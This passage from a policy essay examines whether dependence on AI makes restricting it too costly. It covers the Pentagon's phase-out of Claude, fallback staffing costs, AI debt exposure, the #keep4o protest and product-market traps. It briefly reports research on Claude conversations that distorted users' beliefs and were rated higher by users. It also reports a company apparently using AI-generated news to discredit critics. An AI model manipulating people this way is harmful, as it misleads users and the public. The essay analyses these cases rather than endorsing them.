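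Bargaining probably also slowed the phase-out of Claude, because an organisation that expects an order to lapse has little reason to hurry, even if it could comply easily. A source told Axios that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal just as Hegseth announced the designation (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). In March the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to drag out the phase-out in the hope of a settlement. Some contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

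Small suppliers had a stronger incentive to switch, because they had contracts to lose and presumably much less software to rebuild. According to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, an investor in defence start-ups said that within days of the ban, ten of its portfolio companies had backed away from Claude for defence work and were replacing it.

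The lawsuits explain less of the delay. The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. A California court struck down one in August, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The other stayed in force throughout because the federal appeals court in Washington had not suspended it, and the court upheld it on September 25. The litigation may have encouraged staff to wait, but it did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude or stop removing it.

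Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely. A win for Anthropic would allow the Pentagon to buy Claude again but would not require it to.

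The Pentagon may also not have stopped using Claude completely. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when CNBC asked on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael answered that it was not doing so for "war activities" or supply-chain activities. That answer leaves room for other uses.

### A new supplier, the same dependence

The Pentagon's experience is good evidence that a large organisation can remove an AI supplier it relies on heavily, even in wartime. It is much weaker evidence about whether the Pentagon could work without AI. Kim observes in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, a commentary on the dispute, that the system changed providers without ever fully stopping.

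Reliance on the capability may even have grown during the switch. One official told Vincent that they refused to look at any work their team had not run through AI at least once. Another estimated that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's general AI platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect the AI to their email. This is only one person's estimate, but it suggests that a substitute can be much worse because of how an organisation installs it, even if the underlying model is just as good.

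Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the Pentagon now uses several. This should make the next change of supplier easier, but it costs money because engineers must certify each model and check that important workflows run on more than one. Like Birch, the Pentagon would still be stuck if every supplier had to withdraw the capability.

### What it costs to keep a fallback

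An organisation can stop using AI altogether only if it has people who can do the work, and keeping them idle is expensive. Suppose each clerk at Alder can answer 100 queries a week and earns £31,200 a year. Alder's reserve can handle 6,000 more queries a week than Birch's, so it needs 60 more clerks, at a cost of about £1.9 million a year. If the assistant disappeared for six months, those clerks would answer 156,000 queries that Birch would have to leave unanswered. At a loss of £20 per unanswered query, they would save about £3.1 million. The extra clerks are worth their cost only if the chance of losing the assistant for six months is above 60% a year, which is rather high.

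A cheaper arrangement is to give the 60 clerks other jobs and have them answer queries without AI for one day a month. This takes about 5% of their time and costs roughly £94,000 a year. If their other work can wait during an emergency, the arrangement is worthwhile when the yearly chance of a removal is above 3%. These numbers are invented, but the difference in cost illustrates why drills are more attractive than idle staff, provided that occasional practice keeps people competent.

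The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that regular practice without AI preserves people's skills. Its alternating days gave doctors frequent practice, with the AI off for 47% of examinations after the introductory period, but their unaided detection rate still fell. By comparison, the model in *The enrichment paradox* predicts large benefits from doing only 20% of tasks without AI. If the Polish result is real, practice alone may not be enough when people know that the AI will be back the next day.

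Even a drill that fails to preserve skill can show how much of it remains. Without the AI-free days, the Polish centres could not have measured their unaided performance. A firm could likewise discover that its manual procedure is one of the "fictional" fallbacks Shelby describes while there is still time to fix it.

Common advice on deskilling often doesn't include practising the job without AI. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) lists measures against over-reliance, such as training staff in the limits of AI, requiring human participation in important decisions and periodically reassessing how much people rely on the system. These measures may keep staff alert, but someone who checks an AI's answers every day is not practising the whole job.

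Introducing AI one department at a time can also help, because some departments still know how to work without it. The organisation gets a before-and-after comparison, as the Norwegian trial did, and can learn, before every department depends on AI, what it would lose by removing it. However, the departments that adopt AI last wait longer for the benefits.

Preparation might also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that decision-makers are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know the damage will be manageable. For accidental failures, the paper recommends automatic circuit-breakers that cut off a system quickly and allow a quick restart, like those that halt trading on stock markets. The argument about leaders' willingness is plausible but untested, and none of the studies described here compares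 organisations that hold shutdown drills with similar ones that don't.

Rules for withdrawing an AI system can also discourage organisations from preparing to work without it. Under the Pentagon's memo, a unit could apply to keep Claude only if it had no viable alternative, so a unit that had maintained a good fallback was ineligible. The memo did require applicants to submit a plan for reducing the risk. A stricter version could also require them to build a fallback by a fixed date and show in a drill that it works.

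## Does investment in AI make restriction too costly?

A company like Alder, with trained staff in reserve, could carry on without its AI assistant. The owner of the data centre that ran the assistant has no such fallback, and neither do its shareholders and lenders. Their losses add to the cost of a restriction even if every user copes well.

### How the losses would spread

If a government barred companies from selling their most capable AI agents, AI companies would expect less revenue and rent less computing power. Data centres built to meet that demand would lose value, and some owners would struggle to repay the loans used to build them. Shares in chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers would fall.

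The losses would then reach people who have never used AI. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes how this could happen. Much of the private credit that funds data centres comes from the public, because the lenders invest money for pension funds, life insurers and retirement accounts. Lenders who lose heavily lend less to other businesses, and households with smaller savings spend less. Governments would collect less tax on profits, wages and capital gains while more people claimed unemployment benefits.

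Ramzanali describes a crash that begins when investors lose faith in AI's returns. A broad restriction would probably spread losses in much the same way, because it would also lower expected revenue.

Circular financing could make the damage worse. For example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed more than a dozen such deals, which involved about $300 billion in equity, $650 billion in debt and $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue, according to Mint's *AI, bond yields, cyber top IMF risks to global financial markets*. If the AI company's sales disappoint, the chipmaker loses a customer and part of its investment at the same time.

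A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so adding a fall in share prices to the loss of future profits counts largely the same loss twice. The extra damage comes from bankruptcies, layoffs, forced sales of assets and reduced lending to unrelated businesses.

The cost of a restriction also depends on how broad it is. A data centre can run many models for many purposes, so restricting one use leaves the others available. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5, for example, covered only a few subjects, and the company could still sell the model for everything else. The money invested in AI is therefore a much stronger argument against a general pause than against a limit on one dangerous capability.

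### How much money is at stake

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The expected total for the year is about 2.3% of US GDP (roughly $32 trillion), although some of the money is spent abroad and some on things other than AI.

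Few investment booms in American history have been this large. Ramzanali, using a slightly lower forecast for five companies, finds that their spending is on course to take a larger share of GDP than the Apollo programme, the interstate highways or the broadband boom did at their peaks. The railways may have taken a larger share. Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment could total $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, or about 3.6% of the economy, according to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* (2026).

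Until recently the largest companies paid for most of this investment from their own profits, but they now borrow heavily. The US Federal Reserve examined the borrowing in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report. The figures below come from accounts of that report in Schroeder's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026), Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) and 樊's Chinese news report *美联储重磅报告* (2026). The figures overlap, so adding them together would double-count some amounts.

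| Type of exposure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | $680 billion | Schroeder |
| Public debt for advanced computing still outstanding | over $1.1 trillion | 樊 |
| Guarantees and contract commitments of seven large technology companies | over $2 trillion | Mint |
| Leases those seven companies have signed but not yet begun | nearly $1 trillion | Mint |
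| Exposure of the largest US banks to technology firms, data centres and related borrowers | nearly $1 trillion | Mint |

The stock market is also exposed to AI. Ramzanali cites a December 2025 estimate that the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Tesla) made up 35% of the US stock market. That figure overstates the weight of AI, since Apple and Tesla mostly sell phones and cars. All seven companies' share prices have also moved a lot since the estimate.

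Financial authorities have become more worried as the debt has grown. In April 2026 the IMF thought a slowdown in AI investment would have only a modest effect on financial stability. By October one of its officials was warning that a correction "will affect the real economy", according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

The IMF ran a stress test of a downturn set off by an AI slowdown and fragile bond markets, and found that banks' capital remained robust overall. Banks holding 22% of global banking assets were weak in the test, up from 18% the year before, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. A broad restriction could therefore do serious economic damage, but a government that feared much greater harm from AI could still reasonably choose it.

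### Money already spent

Money invested in AI that nobody can recover is a sunk cost. It is gone whether or not AI is restricted, so it should not affect a rational choice, although people sometimes argue that the world has invested too much in AI to turn back. Investment can still make a restriction more expensive, for a different reason.

Consider a data centre that costs $10 billion to build and would earn $2 billion a year from AI work for six years, after running costs. If a restriction ruled out the AI work, other customers would pay only a third as much. The owner's loss depends on when the restriction begins:

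| When the restriction begins | Already spent | Owner's loss from the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 0 | 12 − 10 = $2 billion |
| On opening day | $10 billion | 12 − 4 = $8 billion |
| After three years | $10 billion | 6 − 2 = $4 billion |
| After six years | $10 billion | 0 |

A restriction imposed before construction costs the owner only the expected profit of $2 billion, because the owner can cancel the project. On opening day the same restriction costs $8 billion, because the owner has already spent the $10 billion to build. The loss then shrinks as the equipment ages.

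The industry's total loss from a restriction will not shrink while companies keep building new data centres faster than old ones wear out. A government could reduce the loss by announcing the restriction several years ahead. Companies would then build fewer data centres, or design them for other uses, and could earn back some of what they had already spent. But the harmful capability would stay in use until the restriction took effect.

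Sunk costs can still create political pressure against restriction. An investor who paid $10 billion for a data centre may lobby to protect the whole $10 billion, and the industry can also spend money on elections. A government may give in to that pressure even if it understands that money already spent shouldn't affect its decision.

### Are AI companies too big to fail?

A company is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that the government would rather rescue it. Ramzanali recounts that the US government provided trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases of securities in the 2008 financial crisis. A government that would rescue an AI company might also hesitate to impose a restriction that could bankrupt it.

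Ramzanali argues that an AI bust would probably cause widespread damage. The largest AI, cloud and chip companies own parts of each other, so trouble at one could spread quickly to the rest. Outsiders also can't easily trace much of the debt. The paper cites an estimate that a bust on the scale of the dot-com crash could wipe out over $20 trillion of American household wealth.

Ramzanali opposes a bailout and thinks a crash would be a good time to regulate. Ramzanali wants Congress to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud service, separate AI developers from data centre owners, and regulate digital companies more like utilities. If the government did give firms financial relief, Ramzanali would want something in return, such as shares for the public.

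Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, rejects the comparison with banks and argues that failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley. The argument is persuasive for a single AI developer, since another company could buy its models and chips and keep serving its customers. It is less persuasive for the lenders. Albergotti wrote in November 2025, before companies issued most of the debt in the table above.

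OpenAI had started that argument two days earlier, when its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was looking for support from banks, private equity and perhaps government. Asked to explain, she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee" that would make the financing possible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop*. With such a guarantee, taxpayers would cover some of the lenders' losses if OpenAI could not pay.

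Friar withdrew the remark the same day, writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had muddied the point (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout (Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*, 2025).

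OpenAI had nevertheless asked for other kinds of help. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) points to a March 2025 letter in which the company urged the White House to offer tax credits, loans and other support to builders of AI infrastructure. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the government to extend a semiconductor tax credit to the wider AI supply chain. Such requests are common in American industry, and they do not show that the government would refuse to restrict AI.

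A rescue might even make restriction easier, because a company that needs public money would struggle to refuse conditions. But a government that takes shares in return would profit from the company's sales. In a conservative opinion piece, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz says that Trump has floated a federal stake in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips.

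### Financial ways to restrain AI

Governments have financial ways to restrain AI that stop short of a ban, and some of them probably weaken as exposure grows.

Lending rules are most useful early. A regulator can make banks hold more capital against data centre loans, or limit how much they lend to companies that depend on each other. Like Alder's reserve staff, these rules make a later shock easier to bear. In October 2026 the IMF urged governments to curb excessive borrowing. If regulators wait until banks are heavily exposed, suddenly tightening the rules could cause the defaults they want to prevent.

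A tax on computing power could start low and rise gradually, giving companies time to adjust. But as the industry grows, the tax brings in more money, and a finance ministry that relies on that money may not want the industry to shrink.

A government's purchasing gives it less influence over companies that have plenty of other funds. Anthropic's defence contract was worth $200 million, while its stock market debut in November 2026 raised $91 billion, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). The Pentagon had more influence over contractors that depended on its business.

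Liability can grow with AI use, because a widely used system can harm more people and expose its maker to more claims. Liability deters a heavily indebted company less, since a bankrupt company cannot pay damages in full. AI companies may also ask for protection from lawsuits. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Congress not to grant it, saying that the best way to guarantee safety is to hold companies liable for what they build (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He was partly responding to a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which had asked for something narrower, a waiver for certain conversations about safety. But OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms involving AI.

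Bessent's position is weak evidence against the idea that financial exposure makes governments give the industry whatever it wants, since the same administration opposed a slowdown but refused to support an exemption.

Insurers may act before governments do because their own money is at risk, and some protection against AI claims is already narrowing. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses for general business liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI, though their availability does not show how many insurers use them. A business whose policy has such an exclusion must buy separate cover or bear the risk itself, which may make it more cautious about using AI. If it uses AI anyway and cannot pay for the harm, the victims will not be fully compensated.

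Lenders can also buy credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default. In November 2026 the price of these swaps reached record levels for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and the data centre company CoreWeave, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Investors who see more risk in a company's debt usually demand higher interest on new loans. That can slow construction even if no government acts, but it doesn't specifically target dangerous capabilities.

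### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

If financial exposure leads governments to protect the AI industry, a large fall in share prices should make them more protective. Share prices fell twice in late 2026, once by a little and once by a lot.

In September, AI shares fell around the world after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 1.2% in early trading on the following Monday, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost as much as 13.2%. Trump responded by calling warnings of an AI takeover a hoax and suggesting that strict rules would bankrupt the industry (enikos.gr's *Τραμπ*, a Greek report that cites Reuters). The fall suggests that investors expect a slowdown to be costly. Trump already favoured rapid AI development, so his response is little evidence that the fall changed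 his mind.

The larger fall began after the Nasdaq Composite reached a record on October 6. The Standard reports that the Magnificent Seven lost more than $4 trillion in combined value in about six weeks. Chauhan reports in *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce* that on November 25 the Nasdaq 100 was briefly 20% below its October high before it recovered most of that day's losses.

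Expected regulation was one of several causes of the loss. Investors thought the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would bring stricter rules and slower data centre construction. They also worried about debt, doubtful returns, inflation, new tariffs and turmoil at Nvidia. Nobody can tell from the total how much of the loss came from expected regulation.

The strongest sign of a more protective government is Trump's campaign to bring Huang back to Nvidia. *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a source who said Trump joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang's return, and the White House confirmed that Trump was "totally involved". Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23. Trump said the fall in AI shares had helped make the case.

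Business Standard explains that Trump's other motives included fear that a Chinese firm would hire Huang and loyalty to an adviser who had donated to the president's ballroom project. Trump also held Nvidia shares worth at least $12.5 million at the end of 2025, though the White House says that outside institutions manage the portfolio. This administration also often intervenes in companies. *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions Intel and U.S. Steel as other examples. The Huang episode therefore shows a president trying to support AI share prices, but the government did not weaken or drop any safety rule in the process.

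But the Democratic leaders in both houses criticised the reinstatement, and a Republican senator, Tim Scott, summoned Huang to testify. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, urged lawmakers to promise the industry "not one dollar more" (Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*). None of this is a restriction either, and the new Congress does not sit until January 2027.

It is also hard to say whether the fall made restriction cheaper. In the data centre example, if investors already expect AI work to bring in $8 billion instead of $12 billion, a restriction on opening day costs the owner $4 billion (8 − 4), half as much as before. But companies that have lost value are also closer to default, so a restriction may be more likely to set off a chain of bankruptcies. By late November CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%, which means investors saw a serious risk of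 not being repaid.

Some investors might even welcome a slower build-out. In *Inflation surge leaves Trump's market rescue plan with nowhere to turn*, Gettys summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that found the rally after Huang's return lasted only one day. The Journal suggested that a measured cut in AI spending might do more to steady the market, and noted that Meta's shares more than doubled in the year after it cut back in 2023. If that is right, a restriction that slowed construction could harm the largest technology companies less than their spending suggests. Chipmakers, data centre developers and their lenders would still lose a great deal.

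## Does the public become less willing to restrict AI as it uses it more?

Elected governments have to consider voters as well as investors, and about half of American adults now use AI chatbots. Barnett gives reasons why wider use could make voters either less or more willing to restrict AI. People who rely on AI at work, or grow fond of an AI companion, may oppose any restraint. But as use spreads, more people may also lose their jobs to AI or suffer from its misuse, and they may want stricter limits. Barnett thinks public dependence would be difficult to reverse, though not as hopeless as recalling a dangerous model after its release.

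The first prediction assumes that people judge a restriction mainly by what they personally would lose, and the second assumes that they notice the harm and blame AI for it.

### Polls on AI use and regulation

Americans took up chatbots quickly between 2023 and 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026 and compare it with earlier ones:

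| Share of US adults who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use ChatGPT | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| use any AI chatbot | – | 33% | – | 49% |
| have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | – | 62% | – | 67% |
| have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | – | 59% | – | 59% |

The figures for use are not strictly comparable. Until 2025 Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about ChatGPT whether they had ever used it. The 2026 question also covered other chatbots, so some of the last increase may come from the new wording. But ChatGPT use had nearly doubled by 2025, before the wording changed.

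The questions about confidence do not measure support for regulation, because someone who doubts that the government can regulate AI effectively may want much stricter rules or none at all. The answers also seem to depend on who is in power. Between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and the share without confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Growing use of chatbots is unlikely to explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions.

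In 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected it to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one. Unease about AI can therefore be common even when many people use it, but a single survey can't show whether the unease grew or shrank as use spread.

Comparing age groups is a rough way to compare heavier and lighter users of AI. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely to use ChatGPT as older adults (57% against 28%). Younger adults are also more likely to expect AI to harm society (48% of those under 30, against 37% of those aged 50 and over). This counts against a simple version of the first prediction, in which using AI makes people favourable to it. It is not strong evidence, because young adults differ from older ones in many other ways, such as having more of their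 careers ahead of them, and someone can expect harm without supporting a particular restriction.

Even a perfect series of polls on regulation could not settle whether using AI makes the public less willing to restrict it, because other events also change support. Suppose 30% of adults use AI, and 60% of users and 70% of non-users support some limit on it. Overall support is then 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 70 = 67%. If half of adults use AI two years later, and a serious accident in the meantime has raised support by 10 points in both groups, overall support rises to 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 80 = 75%.

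Wider use slightly reduced support for the limit, even though total support rose as use grew. If use had stayed at 30%, support would have reached 77%.

Comparing users with non-users does not fully solve the problem either, because people who already like AI are more likely to start using it. A better test would be to give a random half of a large group free access to an AI assistant, then ask everyone a year later which limits on AI they support.

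### Do users notice the harm?

In the Pew survey, 30% of all adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, said that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% of adults said that chatbots hurt it. Fewer people expected AI to affect them badly (31%) than expected it to harm society (40%).

Some people may like conversations that are bad for them. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes a study by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The researchers looked for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which Claude endorsed a conspiracy theory or wrote a romantic message that the user sent word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm.

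If that is common, people's own experience will do little to build support for limits. They may learn more from what happens to a relative, or from the news. People can also easily miss their own loss of skill, because the AI does the work that the skill was needed for. A job loss or a fraud is much harder to overlook, so the second prediction is more plausible for those harms.

### The protest over GPT-4o

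In August 2025 OpenAI suddenly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, where GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. Users who were fond of GPT-4o protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. Many users also resented having no say, and Lai thinks this turned individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reveal little about the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT and did not post.

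*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts in Japanese and English and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito argued more broadly that attachment shortens the period in which companies and regulators can still change a model, which is an emotional version of the first prediction. But the study covered only two days and collected reactions to a removal that had already happened, so it could not test whether a later removal would fail.

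A later removal went ahead despite a bigger protest. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the final retirement.

This time the company gave two weeks' notice, and users had been able to try the newer models for six months while GPT-4o was still available. According to OpenAI (2026), the complaints had also shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a warmer or more enthusiastic style. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

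The 0.1% figure probably understates the model's popularity. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If the figure refers to all users, most of them could not have chosen the model. In late 2026, about one in twelve ChatGPT users paid. If the proportion was similar in January, 0.1% of all users would be about 1.2% of subscribers, which is still a small minority.

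Some of that minority did not accept the new models as replacements. In 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2% of all the posts with interpretable content were mainly about finding an alternative. Wu used an AI model to classify the posts, so these shares are approximate. These users had no good substitute and remained highly dependent on GPT-4o. Most others had already switched, apparently because their dependence had become low enough.

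The case shows that a company can withdraw a product despite users' intense attachment to it, at least if it first improves the substitutes. It is much weaker evidence that a capability can be withdrawn, because ChatGPT continued to offer conversation, advice and help with writing. Developers could also still build on some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A government that banned companion chatbots would leave attached users with far fewer substitutes.

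### How many people are attached to AI companions?

Many young people have tried AI companionship. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend, 68% had asked it for advice on a worry or decision, and 82% had used it to answer a question (Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*). Among daily AI users, 50% had used it as a companion. The figures may not represent all young people in 14 of the countries, where Gallup surveyed people online without selecting them at random (Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots*, 2026).

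These figures measure adoption, so someone who tried a companion once would count. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) asked more directly about dependence. It found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. It then asked 1,000 such users in May 2026 how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Of these, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all (Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*).

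Multiplying the two figures (0.27 × 0.24) suggests that about 6% of adults online would miss it a lot. That is millions of Americans, easily enough for a noisy protest but far from a majority. The estimate also depends on the definition of companionship. In the Pew survey, only 4% of adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support.

What people would lose from a ban also depends on how AI companions affect them. After adjusting for other factors, the Gallup study found that the odds of severe loneliness were about 70% higher among young people who used AI as a companion. For example, if 20% of the others were very lonely, the figure for companion users would be about 30%. The study does not establish whether loneliness leads people to AI companions or the companions make them lonelier. In the first case, a ban might take some comfort away from people who have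 little of it, but in the second, it might eventually help them, even if they opposed it at the time.

### Paying for everyone to quit

People may refuse to give up a product while wishing that nobody had it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found this among American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They ran online experiments in 2023 with more than 1,000 students, using real payments and a procedure that gave participants a reason to name their true price.

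They first asked how much a student would have to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. Then they asked for the price if the other participants at the same college had been asked to deactivate too, also for money. Finally, they asked whether the student would like all the participants' accounts to be deactivated together, including the student's own, and how much that was worth. The average answers from active users were:

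| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | must receive $55 | must receive $47 |
| The student quits and others have been asked to | must receive $39 | must receive $37 |
| All participants quit together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to quit. When asked why they used the platform at all, such users most often cited fear of missing out.

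Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a student. The average user would pay $24 for that, so using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. The same user demands $55 to quit alone, so being off TikTok while everyone else stays on is worth −24 − 55 = −$79. Each student is better off staying than leaving alone, but on average they would be better still if they all left. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

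The $55 measures dependence as defined earlier, because it is what one user loses when the others keep the product. The last row of the table suggests that 1,000 such students would gain $24,000 from a four-week ban, whereas adding up their individual losses would suggest that the ban costs them $55,000. A government that estimates the cost of a restriction by asking each user what they would lose can therefore mistake a gain for a loss.

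Non-users may gain as well. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, reports that the average payment for a campus-wide deactivation rose to $43 when they included the students who did not use TikTok.

The sample was not representative. Only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The students also had to imagine a mass deactivation that might never happen. In the Instagram study they estimated its likelihood at about 45%, but those who thought it more likely favored it even more strongly, so doubt that it would happen probably did not create the result. A general dislike of technology did not create it either, because when the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation and maps apps, users on average wanted the apps to exist.

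A use of AI resembles TikTok, rather than a maps app, if other people's use makes it worse to go without. Suppose most job applicants use AI to send polished applications to hundreds of employers. An applicant who writes each letter without AI falls behind, but when everyone uses AI, nobody stands out and employers have far more to read. Applicants might then refuse to stop using AI on their own but still vote for a limit that applied to everyone.

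A traveller who translates menus with AI doesn't harm travellers who don't, and would simply lose something useful under a ban. Most AI companions are probably closer to this case, although they could come to resemble social media if friends began to share them. So the public may resist restrictions more where AI helps people privately than where they use it mainly to keep up with each other.

The rule also has to cover the people users compete with. If a country restricts an AI tool at home while foreign firms keep using it, its own firms are at a disadvantage, like the student who quits alone.

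### Limiting harm and giving up a tool

Even people who depend heavily on AI can support testing models for dangerous capabilities, because testing takes little or nothing away from most users. Giving up their own assistant would affect them directly. High support for safety rules is therefore poor evidence that the public would accept the withdrawal of AI assistants, and a protest like #keep4o is poor evidence that the public opposes safety rules.

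Many restrictions fall between these two. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5, for example, did not affect most uses. Bursztyn and colleagues think their results especially support rules against design features that disadvantage people who stay off a platform. Such a rule would keep the product available but make it easier to quit.

Barnett wants governments to be able to stop companies from training more powerful models while people go on using the existing ones, partly because this would be politically easier. This approach would suit the many Americans who use chatbots but think AI is advancing too quickly. However, it works only while the existing models are safe enough to leave in use. If people already rely on a model that has the dangerous capability, the government has to filter that capability out or ask them to give up something they use.

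AI companies can also try to change what the public wants. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own models for persuasion. He cites an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. If such campaigns work, public opposition to a restriction may come from industry spending as well as from people's dependence on AI. Barnett considers this influence easier to reverse than dependence.

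Investors expected stricter AI rules after the November 2026 midterm elections, so they do not seem to think that wide use has made restriction politically impossible. The Democrats' victory is weak evidence of what voters think about AI, because people choose a party for many reasons.

People can also easily oppose a data centre while still using AI. The neighbours have to live with the building and any noise, but their chatbot works just as well from a data centre in another state. This is almost the reverse of the TikTok trap, because each town can refuse without giving anything up. But if enough towns refuse, companies will have less computing power to serve everyone, even though none of the residents voted to use AI less.

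## Do governments lose the legal power to restrict AI in use?

Even if voters want to restrict AI, some authority has to impose the restriction. It may lack the legal power to do so. It may have the power but be unable to enforce the restriction, because it has too few inspectors or can't prove a violation. Or it may be able to act and decide not to. A legislature can grant a missing power with one law, but hiring enough people to enforce a restriction well can take years, and an unwilling government may not act until after an accident or an election.

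Dependence could make each of these problems worse. Legislators often exempt products already on sale from new rules, so the later a rule passes, the more existing systems it misses. Regulators may hesitate to switch off a system they use in their own work. Firms that rely on AI may join its makers in lobbying for delay.

### When courts protect reliance

American courts can require officials to consider people who have built their lives or businesses around a government policy. Lawyers call what these people stand to lose "reliance interests".

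The leading recent case is *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), an immigration case. The Trump administration had tried to end DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people who came to the United States as children live and work there. Many had enrolled in degree courses, started businesses or bought homes. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court ruled that the department had acted unlawfully, partly because it had not considered this reliance. But the Court left the department free to end the programme if it weighed what people would lose and decided that other concerns mattered more.

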